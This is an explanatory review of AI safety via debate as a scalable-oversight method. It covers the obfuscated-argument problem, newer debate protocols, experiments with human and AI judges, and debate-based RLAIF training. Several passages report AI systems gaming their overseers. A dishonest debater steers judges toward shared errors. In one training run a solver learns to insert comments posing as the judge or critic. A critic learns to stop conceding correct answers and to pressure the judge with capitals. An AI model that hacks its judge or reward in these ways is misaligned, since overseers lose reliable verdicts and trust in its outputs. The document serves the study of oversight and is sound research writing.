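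Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. Alice claims that it has no factors anyway, and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he can't reliably say which, because that would let him factor the number.

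Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, Alice picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that it supports her answer, then repeats the process. She soon has several false claims to build on, and she may not know which ones they are.

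If an argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake in an unknown place, an honest opponent can say only that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. To have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 950 steps, which defeats the purpose of the debate. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Two later protocols each build on one of those conditions.

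### Writing the whole argument out

In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2023, one AI, Alice, must write a complete argument in steps that a person could check. The other AI, Bob, searches the argument and picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. Because the argument has polynomial length, an honest Bob has time to read all of it, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. For an AI-written contract, a human rater would read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

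People don't always agree, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. Say a model, playing Alice, is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves one out because of a clear flaw, and predicts that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This works only if small changes in people's judgements can't change the final result too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure that sensitivity with a number K. If K is 1, shifting every judgement by at most one percentage point shifts the result by at most one point. The number of ratings needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument, though it is still far too large in the published protocol. With K = 1, Alice's prediction has to be accurate to within about a sixth of a percentage point, and the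 formula gives roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version would need a much cruder test.

Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the models can predict human judgements very accurately, and that there is a complete argument people could follow. For example, a programmer would have to document every piece of code well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Some knowledge may be impossible to set out this way. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could verify.

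### Putting probabilities on the parts

In prover-estimator debate, from 2025, a prover called Alice divides her claim into parts, and an estimator called Bob says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They divide that part again, and so on until a person judges the last piece, so the debate doesn't require a full written argument. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error was large.

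Bob therefore no longer has to find the mistake. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true, while still saying that the whole claim is false. Alice picks a part and says his estimate is too low. If a person then judges that part, Alice gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't profitably challenge, using not much more computing power than she does. This holds only if each claim has a small, fixed number of parts, because the bound on Bob's work grows exponentially with that number.

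But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many parts slightly. To win with a true claim, Alice needs to know whether each part of her argument is true, and the argument has to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, because it can fail only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong.

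The protocol guarantees an honest prover less reward when the chain of reasoning is long. The prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters divide the claim and 1 is the most anyone can win in the last round. If every step of a million-step chain has to be right, dividing it in half each time gives ρ = 2 and d = 20. The guaranteed reward is then about one two-millionth, which would be very hard to train on.

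When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects true and false claims alike. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, and developers could notice the problem during training because Alice's average reward would stay low. The theory is still changing, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

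### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge needs to see. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single ones or zeros) that a judge must read from the question and the transcript to be sure of the right verdict. If a calculation consists of s elementary operations, the judge needs at most

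log₂ s + 3

bits. For a million operations, that is about 23. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that is wrong. Reading which one he named takes 20 bits, and the judge then reads that operation's result and its two inputs. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit has two possible values, so if a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the previous ones, there are fewer than 2^ℓ different places the judge might look. If any of a million bits in the question could change the answer, the judge needs to read at least about 20. That is only a minimum, although the paper concludes that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. By the same formula, a calculation with a trillion operations could take 43.

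These numbers are encouraging, but the number of bits doesn't measure human effort. A judge might need an afternoon to decide whether a study has a clear flaw, even though the answer is only one bit. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is an open question whether debates between real language models scale this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) continues this work with a model that counts the questions put to the human judge.

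### When judges share a mistake

If the outcome of a debate depends on a single check, a judge who gets that check wrong decides the debate wrongly. Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with by adding judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 judges is right about 92% of the time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats consistent human errors as a separate problem, because adding judges doesn't remove them. If a common misconception makes each judge right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

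Debate can make errors that judges share more harmful, because debaters can steer towards them. Suppose ten of Alice's 1,024 invoices are German and show twelve hundred euros as "1.200", which the judge reads as one euro and twenty cents. A check of one random invoice would hit one of these about 1% of the time. A dishonest Bob can pick one every time, and Alice loses even though her total is correct. This is judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Ten more judges who misread the number the same way wouldn't help, but one who knew the German format might.

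Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argued that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). These errors can be subtler than a misread decimal point. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people explained their verdicts in 196 debates where one side used a biased argument, and in 62% of those debates they had sided with the side that used it.

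Carro and colleagues tested the jury idea with panels of AI judges, some of which they had primed with false beliefs. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably improve its verdicts, but diversity, in the form of different models and different assigned personas, seemed to help. After discussion, the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels rose from 58% to 64%, while that of panels without this diversity fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be chance. Since the diverse panels varied both models and personas, the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

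The difference may be due to how judges responded to being outvoted. In the seven-judge panels without diversity, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the diverse panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

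## Do human judges reach the truth more often after a debate?

In most experiments people judge better after a debate, but how much better depends heavily on what they lacked beforehand. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. Debate judges were typically about 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy judges. In the two newest studies, though, debate judges still gave the wrong verdict more than 40% of the time.

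### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran debates of one or two turns on QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, the debates did not improve the judges' accuracy.

A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with reading questions about stories. The judges could not see the story, only the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted from it. They could ask questions for as long as they liked, with a small penalty for each turn. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. The researchers put the best achievable score at about 92.5%. When language models argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no advantage.

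The 2023 models were poor debaters. They quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for human debaters. They were also much worse than people at defending a wrong answer, which made it easier for judges to tell when a lone AI adviser was doing so. Debate adds little when the adviser can't lie well, so this null result probably doesn't apply to later models.

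Accuracy also varied between judges. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. An organisation that used debate would have good reason to test its judges first.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and this time debates between language models helped. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after debate than after consultancy.

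The paper's title refers to a more surprising result, that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. By contrast, when Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbots without an opponent, the more persuasive ones tended to be less accurate. A plausible reason for the difference is that in a debate both sides become more persuasive, and the best case for a true answer is usually better than the best case for a false one.

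### How much of the gain comes from the hidden text?

A judge who can't read the story learns something from every quotation. Suppose the question is why a character leaves town, and one side quotes a line where she opens a letter from her sister. That line would help the judge even if nobody argued about it.

The results from Khan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much access to information matters. Accuracy rose from 60% to 78% when judges heard from one adviser who could quote the story, even though that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by another 10 points, so nearly two thirds of the total gain came without any debate. Some of the remaining 10 points may also be due to information, because an opponent will quote the passages an adviser leaves out.

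Hiding a text also makes the judge's task unusually easy in one respect, because software can confirm that a quotation comes from the story, which stops the debaters from inventing evidence. Someone overseeing an advanced AI may instead be able to see the whole proof or program but not understand it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may also outdo the people who check them in ways unrelated to who can see the text.

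### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

People rarely have opinions about a story they haven't read, but real overseers often have opinions about the question being debated and may keep them whatever the debaters say. To study this, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half accepted mainstream science on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks.

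The participants judged specific claims, such as whether infected people without symptoms carry as much virus as people with symptoms. Copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, debated each claim over three rounds and cited web pages that the participants didn't see. The participants gave a verdict before and after the debate.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
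| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. The single adviser most harmed people with mainstream views, who gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of their sessions with it, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Among sceptics, debate did 4.7 points better than the adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

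The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so a sceptical outlook hardly predicted mistakes on these claims. One reason is that a sound general belief can lead someone to misjudge a specific claim. For example, someone who trusts masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks.

Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate lowered the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335, so after hearing the adviser, judges would have scored better by always saying 50%.

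The comparison with consultancy somewhat favours debate, however. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They still gained about seven points during the debates, but these differences may account for part of debate's 10-point lead over consultancy.

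Rahman and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge as each participant, giving it that person's age, politics, education and answers about COVID-19. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as people. In further tests on climate claims, AI judges were much less accurate when a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, and debate gave steadier results.

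The personas raised accuracy but didn't make the model a good substitute for the person. The persona judges reached the same verdict as their human counterparts in 66.1% of debates. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree in about 61% of debates if their mistakes were independent.

### Claims about unfamiliar technology

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their advantage over the judges was greater knowledge, not a hidden story or special access to sources. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

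The study recruited 507 people online, chosen so that about half began with a false general belief. For example, someone who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed would tend to pick the false statement about US policy in the 1970s (that it only funded exploratory research) over the true one (that it restricted an existing market).

People who read a debate improved significantly, from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. People who questioned a single adviser showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

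The starting scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the participants. If half the judges hold a false belief and everyone answers according to their beliefs, the group will score about 50% however much the public knows. Choosing judges this way helps measure whether a debate can change minds in both directions, but it means that 41.3% does not estimate how well ordinary people would do unaided.

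The debate group also scored about 10 points lower than the consultancy group before either had read anything. The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. With so few people, a 10-point difference in starting scores can arise by luck, and a group that starts low by luck has more room to improve. The study had no group that answered twice without a debate in between, so it can't show how much scores change without one.

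Two other groups in the study read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Their accuracy rose less, from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. The percentages imply that the three groups together had 324 people, of whom 157 were right before the debate and 190 after. Overall accuracy therefore rose by about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is probably a better estimate of the effect than the headline result of 16 points.

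Either way, the three groups together did clearly better than chance but were still wrong about four times in ten. The group that scored 57.6% had only 92 people, so the margin of error runs from about 47% to 68%, and that group alone might have been guessing. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and domain experts did not check them, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

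Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helps people answer related questions. After a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft, some people answered a related question, such as whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, against 50.6% on the earlier question. The researchers conclude that the benefit seems to transfer, because people asked about the debated claim itself scored almost the same, at 57.6%. That reading is generous, because the 58.4% score was not significantly above chance and the difference between the two groups could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

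### Votes, discussion and confidence

Combining judges' verdicts by vote gave the best results. Carro and colleagues grouped the individual verdicts they had already collected and found that the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. When they gave more weight to votes from more confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after. The percentages fit a total of 72 groups, which would mean that the weighting added only two correct group verdicts after the debate.

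Majority voting should produce an improvement of about this size. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. But the researchers had chosen judges with opposing beliefs, who were less likely to make the same mistakes. Majority voting would not protect a panel whose members mostly shared a misconception.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people discussed the case for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed the case with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

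When a panel of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Accuracy fell even on panels where most judges started with the correct belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. For an organisation with several judges, counting their votes separately looks safer than making them agree.

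Another way to get more out of weak judges is to act only on their confident verdicts. People who had read a debate were right in 61.3% of all their verdicts and in 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. An overseer who acted only on these would decide 276 of 1,000 debates, getting 207 right and 69 wrong, and would have to settle the other 724 some other way. Filtering by confidence helped less in the story experiment by Michael and colleagues, where judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% overall.

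### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI models. In one version, the models answered, read the debate and answered again. In another, the researchers first instructed half of the models to hold the false general belief and half the true one, to imitate the human groups.

| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs, half of them false |
|---|---|---|
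| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Only three of these ten changes are statistically significant: the gain for GPT-5.2 in the first column, and those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o in the second. Small open models did worse, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

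The first column mostly reflects the models' existing knowledge. The facts were probably in their training data, so a debate could add little and might confuse them. The second column is hard to interpret because the models had instructions to answer sincerely from an assigned point of view, but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have been keeping to its assigned view rather than failing to follow the argument. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate made the judges with true beliefs slightly more accurate and those with false beliefs slightly less accurate.

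The first column shows that these models, though less capable than the debater, answered 85–93% of the questions correctly without any debate, while people who read the debates got about 58%. Anyone who only wanted the right answer would have done far better by asking one of the models. *Confirmation bias* describes a milder version of this strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. But deferring works only while the model is both knowledgeable and honest, and debate is meant for cases in which nobody can be sure of that.

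### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

A debater can try to win without relying on evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had most often thought guilty. Each participant read one debate without seeing the story and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

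The researchers started with one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four devices, while keeping to the facts of the story:

- anchoring, which makes the judge keep returning to information introduced early on
- verbosity, which makes the argument longer and adds another supporting reason
- fallacies, such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations
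- jargon, meaning technical or legal language that adds no substance

The researchers applied each device to both the true and the false side, in two versions, which gave 64 manipulated debates and, with the four unmanipulated ones, 68 in all.

The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the devices fairly certainly had some effect, but its size is uncertain. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant on its own because too few people saw each one.

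This figure measures the difference between an ordinary debate and a manipulated one, so a side that uses a device will do about 17 points better than if its opponent had used one. In a debate where the true side would normally win 58% of the time, a liar with a working device could lower that to about 49%. If both sides used devices equally well, the effects might cancel out.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. A random piece of jargon would presumably have less effect. But training a model to win debates involves a similar selection, because it reinforces whatever persuades the judge, so the selected debates may be a reasonable stand-in for the threat from such a model.

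The other feature makes debate look weaker than it is. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. Such replies are the main protection that debate is supposed to give. The experiment shows that judges can be swayed by fallacies and jargon when nobody objects to them. A fairer test would let the other debater reply.

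Few people spotted the manipulation by themselves. When asked after giving their verdict, 88 participants correctly identified the side that had used a device, and 48% of them had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the rest. Noticing the device may have protected them, but some may have found it easier to see faults in an argument they had already rejected.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This 22-point gap is larger than the one linked to the devices, but it is weak evidence that speaking order mattered. There were only four stories, and each kept the same order in all its debates, so the two in which the true side spoke first may just have been easier.

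Averaging those two figures gives about 52%, assuming roughly equal numbers of people judged each pair of stories, as the researchers planned. The judges hardly did better than guessing, although every debate had an honest side with full access to the story. The cases were hard by design, since the false suspect had already fooled many readers. Still, 52% is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found for another hidden text.

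Among judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on motive or opportunity instead. The researchers suggest giving judges a checklist that makes them examine the evidence for each claim before deciding. Nobody has yet shown that this works for AI debates, and people who think about physical evidence unprompted may just be better judges.

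### Comparing the experiments

| Debates | What the judges lacked | Before or without debate | After debate | Gain | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | The story | 50% (chance) | 84% | 34 points | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI arguing | The story | 50% (chance) | 78% | 28 points | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 88% | 28 points | 78% |
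| Rahman and colleagues | Web sources | 63.2% | 70.1% | 6.9 points | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 points | 48.8% |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | The story | 50% (chance) | About 52% | About 2 points | Not tested |

The largest gains came when debaters could quote a text that the judges couldn't see, although hiding the text didn't produce a gain with the detective stories. The tasks, debaters and judges also differed between studies, so the table can't isolate the effect of hiding the text. Debate's lead over a single adviser was more consistent, at between 9 and 10 points in four of the five comparisons. The exception involved the weak AI debaters of 2023.

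That lead depends on an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, which few people would tolerate in practice. The detailed results from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. When the adviser argued for the truth, judges finished with 84% correct, and when it argued for a falsehood, they finished with 37%. If it told the truth a share *q* of the time, and people reacted to it in the same way, their accuracy in per cent would be

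84*q* + 37(1 − *q*)

This reaches the 70% that people achieved after debates once *q* is about 0.7. With an adviser that was right nine times in ten, judges would reach about 79%, well above the result for debate. Debate therefore makes judges somewhat less accurate when the AI is usually right and honest, but limits the damage when it isn't. How valuable that protection is depends on how likely the AI is to mislead people, which overseers don't know.

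Even this protection depends on one debater always arguing for the truth, as the researchers arranged in every experiment. If nobody knows the answer to a question, both debaters might be wrong, and the judge would have no correct side to choose.

A judge who is right 58% of the time is not accurate enough to decide whether a medicine is safe or a program is ready to run, but might still be useful for training a model. If honest debaters win 58% of their debates, a model could learn over many thousands of debates that honesty wins more often. But this works only if the judge's mistakes don't follow a pattern that a debater can learn. There is some reason to doubt that, because in the detective debates the same kinds of rhetoric worked for either side.

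All the AI debates in the table were also free-form, so the debaters could choose their own arguments within limits on length and number of turns. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. In the protocols theorists have proposed, the two sides instead narrow their disagreement until the judge has only one small point to check, such as a single invoice. The human judges in the table's experiments had to weigh the whole exchange and decide which side sounded right. Their scores are therefore good evidence about free-form debate but little evidence about whether people could settle the much smaller questions that a narrowing debate would leave them.

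## What happens when an AI judges the debate or is trained to win it?

Training a model through debate takes far more verdicts than people can give, so researchers usually let a weaker AI judge. A critic often makes that judge more reliable. In one experiment, a model quickly learned to fool the judge when there was no critic, and adding one prevented this. But critics also learn to fool the judge unless researchers limit what the critics can write.

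### Why people hand over the judging

Suppose a training run has 100 steps with 500 debates in each. A person who took ten minutes to judge each debate would need about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about an experiment at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that a single attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens.

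In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the output of the model being trained, and its verdict is used as the reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of AI to judge the training of the next. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, but would not judge individual answers.

Like RLHF, RLAIF rewards wrong answers that look right to the judge.

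### Weak judges with nothing hidden from them

The first broad test of AI judges gave mixed results. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debate each other on questions from nine datasets, with mostly weaker models as judges. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is easy to beat, so comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a better test.

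Debate passed that test when the debaters could quote an article the judge couldn't see. Most judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was more accurate without debate.

In another version, the AI chose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, it was about as convincing defending a wrong answer as a right one. When it faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. This is a good tradeoff for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

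### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues used newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy than one in which the model has to defend an answer it didn't choose.

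The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. F1 combines two things, how many of the right solutions the judge approves and how many of its approvals are deserved:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of right solutions approved, FP the number of wrong solutions approved and FN the number of right solutions rejected. The same formula, with the roles swapped, gives an F1 for spotting wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 60%, and its F1 is 120/160 = 0.75 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

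| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own check, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, could be chance | 82% → 31% |
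| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, could be chance | 67% → 53% |

The first gain is sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to their two conditions, a critic that is better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said. Both conditions are plausible, but both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the results can't show whether each one is necessary.

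It is also unclear how much checking the successful judges did. With a critic present, their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, as it would be if they had copied its verdicts. A judge that copies is useful only as long as the critic is honest, and the checking rates in the table don't show what a judge does when the critic is wrong, because they cover only correct verdicts.

### One critique may be enough

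Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, a second adviser using as much computing power was no substitute for the critic. An organisation that wants one verdict per answer could therefore save money by replacing the debate with a single independent critique written by a model.

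Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found something similar using best-of-N, a method that has a model write many solutions and keeps the one the judge rates highest. This imitates training, which also favours solutions the judge rates highly. Suppose one solution in ten is wrong but so persuasive that the judge always prefers it. The chance that such a solution is selected is 10% with one draft, but about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with ten.

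On programming problems, choosing solutions this way made the judge approve more of them, but fewer were correct. When a critic commented on every solution before the judge scored it, accuracy rose instead. Selecting the most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference. On logic puzzles, selecting solutions helped even without a critic, so this method doesn't always fail with a weak judge. The experiment used only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

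### Training a solver against a critic

Selection leaves the model unchanged, whereas training can teach it tricks that it then uses on every question. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training debaters to win debates about a hidden story made the judge more accurate. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo retrained on human verdicts. Before retraining, the model had agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time.

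Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe the Google DeepMind experiment in a paper with the same title as the post. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but kept those answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure the results. Each round went as follows:

1. The solver, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned in private and then wrote out a solution.
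2. The critic, the same model with different instructions, read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. If six votes went to the solver, it got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusted the shared model to make well-rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. The judge never changed.

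For comparison, the researchers trained the solver without a critic, and also trained it on the true answers.

| Reward came from | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy with further training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell, while the reward kept rising |
| The judge, after a critique | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| The true answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows (2.1 of 4.7 points). The judge itself solved only 66.7% of such problems, so even without a critic, its training had briefly produced a model better than the judge.

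Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took mathematical shortcuts but didn't learn to add these comments.

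Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves 70 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones is 75% accurate, and so is a judge that approves 55 right ones and 5 wrong ones. The first scores 0.19 and the second 0.47, because the first hardly distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones. In the study, the judge's coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic and held up much longer with one.

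That stability matters more than the two extra points of accuracy, because on a task without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop. The two-point difference is also less certain than it looks, since it comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, and the statistical analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

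Debate training may have been stable partly because the solver learned more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so it had less opportunity to discover tricks in the same number of steps. The higher peak and the absence of impersonation suggest that the critic also made a difference, but a comparison at equal learning speed would be more convincing.

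### What training did to the critic

Critics needed word limits because the judge favoured long critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more. It soon won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic also has an advantage because it writes its attack after seeing the solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced. But even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake, so the limits can also prevent useful critiques.

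The critic learned some bad habits even with a limit. Its standard instructions were to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did later, because conceding reduced its reward. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold text and capitals to demand a verdict. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, the rewards overrode that instruction too, and training brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak.

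Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a dishonest critic's tricks crowd out substantive criticism. The dishonesty itself doesn't trouble them much, because the critic only has to make the solver better. When training ends, developers keep the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

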